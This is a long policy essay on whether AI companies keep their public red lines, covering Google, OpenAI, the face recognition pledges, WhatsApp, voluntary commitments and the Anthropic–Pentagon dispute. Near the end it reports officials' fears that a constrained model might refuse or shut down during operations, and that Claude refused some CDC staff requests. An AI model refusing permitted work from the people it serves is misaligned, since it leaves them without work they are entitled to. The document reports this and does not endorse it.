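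Trust gets harder to sustain as the group grows. The White House accord has six signatories, so each has to trust five others. Suppose one company racing ahead is enough to end the delay, and each of the five has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word. The chance that all five do is then 59%. If better auditing raised each company's chance to 97%, the combined chance would be about 86%. This calculation leaves out every company that did not sign, including the Chinese developers. Amodei has said that democracies can slow down only so far because they feel they must keep a lead over China.

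Which table is more accurate depends on what the companies want, and their public statements are weak evidence of that. Karnofsky doubts that all of them would prefer a joint pause. The 2026 pledges can't settle the question because neither calls for any delay; at most, they remove the excuse for not hiring an auditor.

Optimists can cite Rosenbacke and colleagues, who examined fifty older ways of holding people to account and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Bank supervision, for example, began as an agreement among the banks before statute made it binding. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also considers the accord a positive step in many ways. But a list of mechanisms that lasted will leave out most of the voluntary schemes that failed. Companies signed the White House's *Voluntary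 AI Commitments* (2023) intending to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. Three years later, the government was again asking them for voluntary promises.

A law that applied to every company and carried penalties would deal with the excuse more directly, and some companies say they want one. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, as Khan (2026) describes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. But a company risks little by asking for a law while Congress is deadlocked, and a company that helps write the law may hope for one it already satisfies.

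### What an enforcer can get wrong

An enforcer can keep a bad line in place. If a statute had fixed the threshold for autonomous replication that Anthropic downgraded in 2024, the company might have spent years building safeguards it no longer thought necessary, while the law left out newer dangers until it was amended. The state laws avoid this by letting companies revise their frameworks, which is also why they do so little to stop companies from weakening them. A legislature could require outside approval only for changes that loosen a line, if someone could identify those changes quickly enough.

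The enforcer's own incentives can also distort its decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An evaluator who is blamed for every approved model that does harm, but never for blocking a harmless one, will tend to withhold approval. They suggest judging a decision by whether it was reasonable given the evidence at the time, rather than by its outcome.

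Enforcement can also make companies promise less. Under SB 53, a cautious company that makes specific commitments takes a greater legal risk than a rival that promises to "consider appropriate measures", because the rival's promise gives the attorney general almost nothing to check. The cautious company's lawyers will therefore ask for words like "generally" and "where feasible" well before its first violation.

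Companies can keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents they write to comply with the law, as OpenAI can with its two frameworks. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described the RSP as its voluntary policy, which could go further than the law required. Separating the documents may well preserve bolder promises that lawyers would otherwise have deleted. But the boldest promises could then be ones no attorney general can enforce, although a company that lied about keeping them would still risk a case for making misleading statements about its risks.

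A government may also want a company to drop its red line. Officials can be customers, and can worry more about a foreign rival than about a dangerous product at home. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. His administration has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), although it was not law when AGORA recorded it in July. If Congress passed such a framework without an equivalent duty, it could free companies from the only American obligation to follow what they publish.

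Secrecy adds to the problem. In August 2026 leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary system that lets the government review their most advanced models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the system's terms, including its thresholds and the models it covers. Employees and journalists would struggle to tell whether officials were enforcing such terms strictly, waiving them for a favoured company or using them to press for something else.

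Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who is building the task force's reporting system, works for the department that fought Anthropic, eventually in court, over the company's limits on military use. He may run the system fairly, and the department has every reason to stop amateurs from learning to make a pathogen. But a company that bans mass surveillance would be unwise to rely on the department to enforce that ban. A government that enforces a weapons threshold well may still be a poor enforcer of restrictions on what it can buy. For those restrictions, a company needs an enforcer that the government can't easily overrule, such as an independent court.

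## Did precise and public pledges last? The record at technology companies

Independent bodies have rarely enforced technology companies' promises about how people may use their products. Most of these promises depended on their wording and on the people who had heard them, so they are a fair test of whether precise limits outlast vague ones and whether publicity protects a limit. Of six well-known pledges on weapons, police work and private data, three are gone. The other three lasted at least three years, though two of them cover less than they first seemed to.

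### Google's four exclusions

In early 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. On 7 June Google published a set of AI principles that ended with four things it would not design or deploy:

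- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would accept a material risk of harm if the benefits substantially outweighed it;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them;
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

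Google called its principles "concrete standards", but most of the list takes considerable judgement to apply. The first item requires weighing harms against benefits, and the third relies on international norms that governments dispute. The ban on weapons comes closest to a rule, but it doesn't cover a general-purpose system that an army uses for fighting. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The principles had no amendment clause, though Google said it was willing "to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

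These gaps soon mattered. While the pledge was in force, Google took on Project Nimbus, a contract that supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google could reasonably have argued that cloud software is not a weapon under the pledge's 2018 wording. The pledge may have lasted as long as it did partly because it allowed so much.

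Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Fortune (2025) reported that the company referred journalists who asked about the change to a blog post that did not mention the old promises. Google's *Responsible AI* post said that billions of people now used AI, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. Senator Markey's office complained that the closest the post came to acknowledging the removal was a line about pursuing AI "responsibly".

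Google kept the two vaguest items on the list in a weaker form. It still says it will weigh benefits against risks and stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It removed the two items that named an activity, weapons and surveillance. Kennedy described judges making a similar change when they replaced a rule with a test of reasonableness. Google can now take on weapons work and say the work passed an assessment the company has applied since 2018.

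It has since taken on a lot of military work. In July 2025 it signed one of four Pentagon contracts, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to contract papers obtained by Biddle (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). In April 2026 it extended that contract to classified work while some of its researchers protested (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026).

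A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post describes the reported terms, which Reuters could not verify. Under these terms, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that it should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google cannot veto lawful decisions. If the report is right, surveillance and weapons are back in a Google document, this time as uses that the Pentagon agrees it should avoid but Google can't prevent. Google (2026) says that its principles, as revised in 2025, continue to guide its work.

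Some staff still object. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says he fought the Pentagon deal from inside the company. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the deal. She used sick leave and holiday, then resigned in October 2026. She told Biddle she objected to helping to kill people and to making war easier to escalate. She had joined while the pledge still stood, so she could have complained that Google had broken its word, but her stated reasons were about the work itself. That fits Snyder and Borghard's finding that people care more about a policy than about whether it matches an earlier promise. A staff revolt had led Google to make the pledge in 2018, but the protests in 2026 did not stop the contract.

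### OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI's rule was much plainer. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that week that OpenAI had removed the second example. The new policy told customers not to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

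Schelling's argument favours lines like a ban on all military use, but OpenAI's ban was also very broad. OpenAI told Army Technology that it was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old policy left it unclear whether such work counted as "military". A written exception for defensive cybersecurity would have solved this problem, but OpenAI deleted the whole category instead.

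The ban was weak even before the deletion. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban if the Pentagon became a customer, and some custom chatbots on its site suggested that American military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. OpenAI described the later rewrite as an effort to make the policy "clearer" and "more readable", but its spokesperson declined to say whether the new ban on harming others covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought the new wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons, narrowly defined.

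The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the January 2024 edit as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service. It does not mention the military or record when the ban began, so it is uncertain how long the ban lasted. Because the old wording was precise, a reporter could see within days exactly which words had disappeared, but the publicity did not lead OpenAI to restore them. Identifying the change would have been far harder if the old policy had merely asked customers to act responsibly.

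OpenAI's latest policy took effect on 20 November 2026, thirty days after the company announced it. It bans developing, buying or using weapons, and it requires OpenAI's approval for any national security, intelligence or police work. OpenAI may also grant particular partners exceptions to some of its restrictions. In a separate document of principles, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". These limits resemble the red lines in its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. But the document says that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", and it doesn't rule out offensive operations. OpenAI argues that a line between attack and defence would not work because people can describe the same operation as either.

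OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into "case law". Courts that build case law publish their judgments and do not sell anything to the parties. OpenAI says it will share its precedents within the company, subject to legal and security limits, so most outsiders will not know what earlier decisions have allowed. Volokh's account of precedent suggests that the first few approvals could strongly influence later ones.

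The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic and Meta, along with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as companies that once banned military applications but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

### Three face recognition pledges in four days

In June 2020, protests against police violence spread across the United States after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Researchers had already found that some face recognition systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced a limit on the technology within four days of one another.

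IBM went first, on 8 June, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition or analysis software. He also said it opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. In 2023 journalists reported that IBM had won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for Britain's Home Office, which would help police and immigration staff match photographs as well as fingerprints. IBM replied that the system was not a general-purpose product, could not process video, and would not be used for mass surveillance.

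That answer is consistent with the 2020 letter. Many readers probably thought IBM was leaving the business altogether, but the words "general purpose" mattered more than they had seemed to.

Amazon announced on 10 June 2020 that it would stop police from using its face recognition service, Rekognition, for one year. It exempted organisations that search for missing children and victims of trafficking, and said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Congress had not passed any by May 2021, when Amazon extended the pause until further notice.

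The announcement referred to police use of the technology in general, but Amazon's terms of service only bar police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and they allow its use to find missing people. In January 2024 it emerged that the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition to look for images containing nudity, weapons or explosives. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the pause, since Rekognition has many features that don't compare faces. Because the rule was precise, Amazon could answer clearly, and outsiders could see how much the rule left out.

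Microsoft said on 11 June 2020 that it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law on the technology, grounded in human rights. The pledge did not cover police forces abroad. In May 2024 the company added the same restriction to the terms of the cloud service through which it sells OpenAI's models. The first version of the new terms seemed to bar American police from the service entirely, which Microsoft said was a mistake. Microsoft thus extended its pledge to a product that did not exist when it made the pledge, while OpenAI and Google were loosening their limits on military work.

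The three companies were probably giving up very little money. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, had been paying less than $15 a month for the service. A thousand sheriff's offices paying $15 a month would have brought Amazon only $180,000 a year, while a Pentagon contract can be worth up to $200 million.

### WhatsApp's assurances about Facebook

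Facebook agreed in February 2014 to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion. Jan Koum, one of WhatsApp's founders, assured users that nothing would change for them, and wrote the next month that he would not have agreed to the deal if it had meant giving up the company's values. In April an official at the US Federal Trade Commission warned both companies that they still had to honour WhatsApp's privacy promises. The official said they would need users' express consent before using data they had already collected for a new purpose.

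The assurances lasted two and a half years. In August 2016 WhatsApp said it would start sharing phone numbers and other account information with Facebook. Existing users had thirty days to stop Facebook from using the data for advertising, but could not stop WhatsApp from sharing it for other purposes, such as fighting spam.

The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017 for misleading the officials who had reviewed its purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had told them in 2014 that it could not reliably match accounts on the two services automatically, although its staff knew that this was possible. The fine was not for breaking a promise to users, and it was less than 1% of what Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp.

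Users reacted most strongly to a later update to WhatsApp's privacy policy, announced in January 2021, which mainly concerned messages to businesses. Many people wrongly thought that Facebook would be able to read their private chats, and millions downloaded rival apps. WhatsApp postponed the deadline for accepting the update by three months and then went ahead. The larger retreat in 2016 had caused far less trouble, perhaps because the 2021 update required people to click a button. A company can't easily predict how much a broken promise will hurt it if the reaction depends on how people find out. WhatsApp still shares data with Facebook's parent company, Meta, and in 2025 it began showing advertisements, which its founders had long opposed.

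### Comparing the six pledges

The table compares the pledges. The durations for the three face recognition pledges are minimums, measured to a date on which the company either extended the pledge or said it still applied.

| Pledge | Wording | Whole category or matter of degree | Stated route for change | Time survived | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: weapons and surveillance | Mostly vague | Category for weapons, degree for surveillance | A general willingness to adapt | 6 years 8 months | Repealed in February 2025 without naming the deleted list |
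| OpenAI: military use | Fairly precise | Whole category | Ordinary edits to the policy | Unclear; in force in 2023 | Deleted in January 2024 in a general rewrite |
| Amazon: police face recognition | Precise | Category, with exemptions | One-year term, then until further notice | At least 3 years 7 months | Held, with narrow terms |
| IBM: face recognition | Vague ("general purpose") | Category with a qualifier | None | At least 3 years | Held on IBM's own reading |
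| Microsoft: police face recognition | Precise | Whole category, US police only | Ends when Congress passes a suitable law | At least 3 years 10 months | Held, and extended to a new product |
| WhatsApp: sharing data with Facebook | Vague | Whole ("nothing" would change) | Revision of the privacy policy | 2 years 6 months | Reversed in August 2016 |

Two of the three precise pledges survived, compared with one of the three vague ones. That slightly favours precision, but chance could easily produce it. If wording made no difference and any three of the six pledges were equally likely to survive, a result at least this favourable to precision would occur half the time, because 10 of the 20 possible sets of three survivors include at least two precise pledges. OpenAI's ban, the plainest of the six, also did not survive, while Google's vague list lasted more than six years.

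The subject of the pledge better separates those that lasted from those that did not. All three face recognition pledges survived and the other three did not, which would happen by chance only one time in 20. This pattern too deserves some caution, because anyone who looks through six cases for a pattern will usually find one. The three companies that made the face recognition pledges also acted in the same week and for the same reasons, so their pledges are closer to one case than to three.

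Still, commercial incentives plausibly explain why three pledges survived and the others did not. Selling face recognition to American police brought in little money and a lot of bad publicity. Military contracts and Facebook's advertising business were worth far more, so Google, OpenAI and WhatsApp had much stronger reasons to change their pledges. The reversals on military work at Anthropic and Meta also fit this explanation. If it is right, we can learn little from the three surviving pledges about how to design a red line, because they never faced the kind of pressure that led companies to abandon the others.

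Precise wording seems to have mainly affected how the companies retreated or defended themselves. OpenAI had to delete specific words, and a reporter noticed. Amazon and IBM could leave their pledges unchanged and point to what the wording didn't cover. Google never specified precisely what its list forbade, so nobody can say exactly when the list stopped constraining its military business.

It is harder to tell whether publicity helped pledges last, because all six companies made their pledges in public and there are no secret pledges to compare them with. Google and OpenAI both announced new policies without mentioning what they had removed. They may have thought that drawing attention to the removals would hurt them, though careless drafting could also explain the omissions. If they did expect a penalty, it affected how they announced the new policies but did not stop them from dropping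 the pledges.

Six famous cases are too few to show why some pledges lasted and others didn't. They differ in wording, subject, customer, year and money at stake, so there are almost as many possible causes as cases. They are also a skewed sample, because newspapers don't cover companies that keep a dull promise for ten years or drop one that nobody remembered.

### The White House commitments

A larger count avoids some of this problem because it starts from a fixed list of promises and companies. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

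The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched for documents in which each company showed that it had done what the indicator described. A company got one point for an indicator if they found enough evidence by the end of 2024 and none otherwise. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

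OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic got 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Companies that signed in the first round, in July 2023, scored much higher than those that signed two months later. The researchers suspect the promises were closer to what the early signatories already did.

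The results for individual promises bear more directly on whether companies keep the ones that outsiders can easily check:

| Promise | Companies that met it | Easy for outsiders to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 | Yes |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Yes |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 of 16 | Yes |
| Share information with government | 2 of 16 | No |
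| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 | No |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 | No |

The scores are based only on what each company has published about itself, so a promise that is hard to check from outside will get a low score even if the company keeps it. Some companies may well have programmes against insider threats and prefer not to describe them. This may be partly why companies seem to have kept the promises that people could check. Those promises also took little effort to keep. Every company wants to advertise what its model can do, and membership of a consortium run by a government institute was enough for all 16 to meet the promise to join a forum.

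Rewards for outsiders who report flaws provide a better test. Outsiders can easily check whether a company offers them, because the company has good reason to advertise them, but setting up and paying for a programme takes some effort. Companies averaged only 34% on this pledge and eight scored zero, so being easy to check was clearly not enough to make companies keep it.

Watermarking, or marking content so that people can tell AI made it, appears to show the opposite, with an average of 92%. But half of the companies do not make models that produce sound or images, so many met the promise without doing anything. The eight that do make such models still averaged 84%, the highest for any commitment. Most of those eight also helped run an industry body that sets standards for labelling content. This suggests a shared technical standard can help, although the companies that joined may have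 already wanted labels.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but their scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. Of the 16 companies, three met two of the three indicators, two met one, and eleven met none, for 8 points out of a possible 48. Secrecy may explain some of the low scores, since describing a security system in detail can help thieves. But each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

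Vague promises created the opposite error. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its services prevents it from detecting some abuse. The promise did not say how much was enough, so the researchers gave credit for any reasonable step. Because the scale had only two values, even a small step could count as success.

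The wording also limited what the companies had promised. The first version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. Read literally, it required nothing of a company whose models never caught up with GPT-4. The version for the September signatories compared new models with the company's own best one. Wang and colleagues ask that future commitments be precise, suit the kind of company that signs them, and include a public report after about six months. Such a report could also help show whether the promise changed a company's behaviour, which the researchers' scores cannot show.

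### The Seoul promise and the pause pledges

The commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check in at least one respect. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and an outsider can check this by looking for the document. By December 2025, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published one. (METR's total of twelve includes the frameworks of Magic and Nvidia, which joined later.) The six that had not were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI.

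So 62.5% of the signatories kept a public promise with a fixed deadline and an obvious test, though some of them were late. There was no penalty for missing the deadline. Some of the others may have seen no point in a framework because they were not building models close to the most dangerous levels. That excuse is harder to accept for Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute includes among nine leading developers. The institute reports in its index that Z.ai still had no published framework, and it advises Mistral to publish a full one.

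Publishing a framework is also much easier than obeying it. The same index records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from promises to pause, and that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do, as Anthropic does in version 3 of its RSP.

For the index, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents. Five of the nine companies also answered the institute's survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's marks confidential. It admits that it can't verify what companies report about themselves. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that, like Mistral, publish their models' weights and leave customers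 to add safety controls.

This method is better suited to a general assessment than to counting broken promises. None of the 37 indicators specifically measures pause commitments, and the summary doesn't give a test for when a commitment counts as weakened. Two careful people could disagree about whether a company that adds a condition about its rivals has weakened a promise or made it more realistic. The finding is stronger where a company has deleted a clear sentence than where it has rewritten a complicated one.

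Only four of the nine companies retreated, but they were nearly all of the companies that had made a serious promise to pause. Those four received the four highest grades for their safety frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published no framework, and according to the index, nothing in xAI's procedures connected a breached threshold to a decision about release, so these three companies had no promise to pause that they could weaken.

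According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But the proposals required well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

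## Does a line hold when a powerful customer wants it gone? Anthropic and the Pentagon

The face recognition pledges that survived at IBM, Amazon and Microsoft cost those companies little. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two use restrictions for the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), a customer that could do it serious damage. Officials threatened the company and then punished it, and the two sides were still in court in November.

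### The last two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). But the terms had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lethal autonomous warfare roughly means using Claude in weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

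For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to the Pentagon platform GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In the contract negotiation, Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions in its military terms and kept these two.

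Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each of the two remaining limits. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". For instance, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for its staff to read, and a model could combine them into a profile of every person they mention. Better models would make the surveillance problem worse, but they could one day remove the objection to autonomous weapons, which makes the weapons limit a little like an if-then commitment.

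Anthropic had no way to enforce either limit. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or technically block a prohibited use, so it had only the Pentagon's contractual promise to rely on.

### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy, and granting it might have encouraged other suppliers to ask for exceptions too.

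Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. The threats seemed inconsistent, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy and the other that the department needed it, but either gave Anthropic a reason to sign.

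Amodei refused publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He stressed how much Anthropic had already done for the military, including putting its models on the government's classified networks before any other leading AI company. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

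President Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic received a formal letter on 4 March.

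That morning Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had signed a memo calling the company an unacceptable threat to national security. No deal followed, but the email shows that Anthropic was still bargaining over wording after its refusal. A contract might have kept both limits in full, or kept their wording but narrowed what they covered.

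### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials should decide, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeals court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a company that has chosen to become part of military systems can't also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

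This argument doesn't depend on trusting Hegseth. Suppose Larkfield supplied the software a future government used to defend an ally, and Larkfield's chief executive thought the ally didn't deserve defending. Many people who admire Anthropic's refusal would be alarmed if Larkfield restricted that use in its contract.

The Pentagon also argues that a supplier's limits could fail soldiers in the middle of an operation. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. A commander facing incoming missiles may have only minutes to act. The limits could also be unclear. If an officer spends two seconds approving each target that a model suggests, people could reasonably disagree about whether the weapon is autonomous.

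Officials also doubted they could trust Anthropic's future models. A model's makers can't fully explain its behaviour, and testers may miss a fault. The Pentagon feared a company with strong moral views might quietly train them into a later version. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three appeal judges took this worry seriously at a hearing in May. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box".

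Some of these fears were overstated. Anthropic can't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the department tests each new version and decides when to use it. In a court declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. He left that claim out of his next declaration a week later, and the government's lawyers eventually said that access to installed models was not the department's real concern.

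The argument about failed operations is also flawed because contract terms are separate from training. A model may carry out a task that the contract forbids or refuse one that it allows. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because they were using the ordinary commercial version. Deleting the two military limits would not have prevented those refusals. Still, a supplier that cares about a limit may well train later models to respect it, so the Pentagon had some reason to ask what Anthropic might do.

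The argument about democratic control is the stronger of the two, but it mainly justifies the Pentagon buying from another company, which nobody disputed it had the right to do. It doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a firm that sells boots to the army should have to cancel its subscription. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order to contractors.

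### What the refusal cost

Agencies began to drop Claude within hours. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stayed in force, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. It gave these figures in a lawsuit in which large losses helped its case. Judge Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March, less than a month after Trump's announcement, so much of the predicted damage may never have happened.

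The formal letter was also much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers on 5 March that the letter plainly applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. He had a strong incentive to reassure them, but the government's lawyers later described the letter's scope in similar terms.

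Anthropic's losses are harder to establish. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation had already cost it billions. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen, but Lin gave the revenue figures little weight because they came after she had blocked the measures. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Lin that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

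Anthropic also had something the government wanted. In April it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and was soon discussing it with senior White House officials. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it. A company with an ordinary product would have had less protection from an angry customer.

### Two laws and two rulings

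Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 law lets a company go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days. Anthropic challenged the other designation in San Francisco, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

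| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (the 2018 law) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Emergency ruling | Judge Lin blocked the designation on 26 March | The judges left it in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that officials had punished it for criticising the government, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also thought the older law was about covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic, rather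 than from the undersecretary for intelligence. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favour of some agencies that had taken no final action.

She did not protect the two limits. The Pentagon could still drop Anthropic because of them, as long as it did so lawfully. If Hegseth had let the contract expire and said nothing, Anthropic would have had much less to sue over.

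The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, ruled for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In April the judges had refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

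Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, describes the majority's reasons. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation abroad. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an operation fail. He thought weighing such risks was a job for the president and the defence secretary. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

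The courts therefore disagreed about why officials had acted, as well as about the wording of two laws. Lin thought it was because Anthropic had criticised them in public, while the majority in Washington thought it was because the company had refused a contract term that officials considered essential. Both could be partly true, since Anthropic did both at the same time.

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she said Hegseth had spectacularly overreached. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment points out that the department used a rarely invoked law when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

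The September ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain, including work by its contractors. It did not revive the government-wide ban or the order for contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, which Lin had blocked in the other case.

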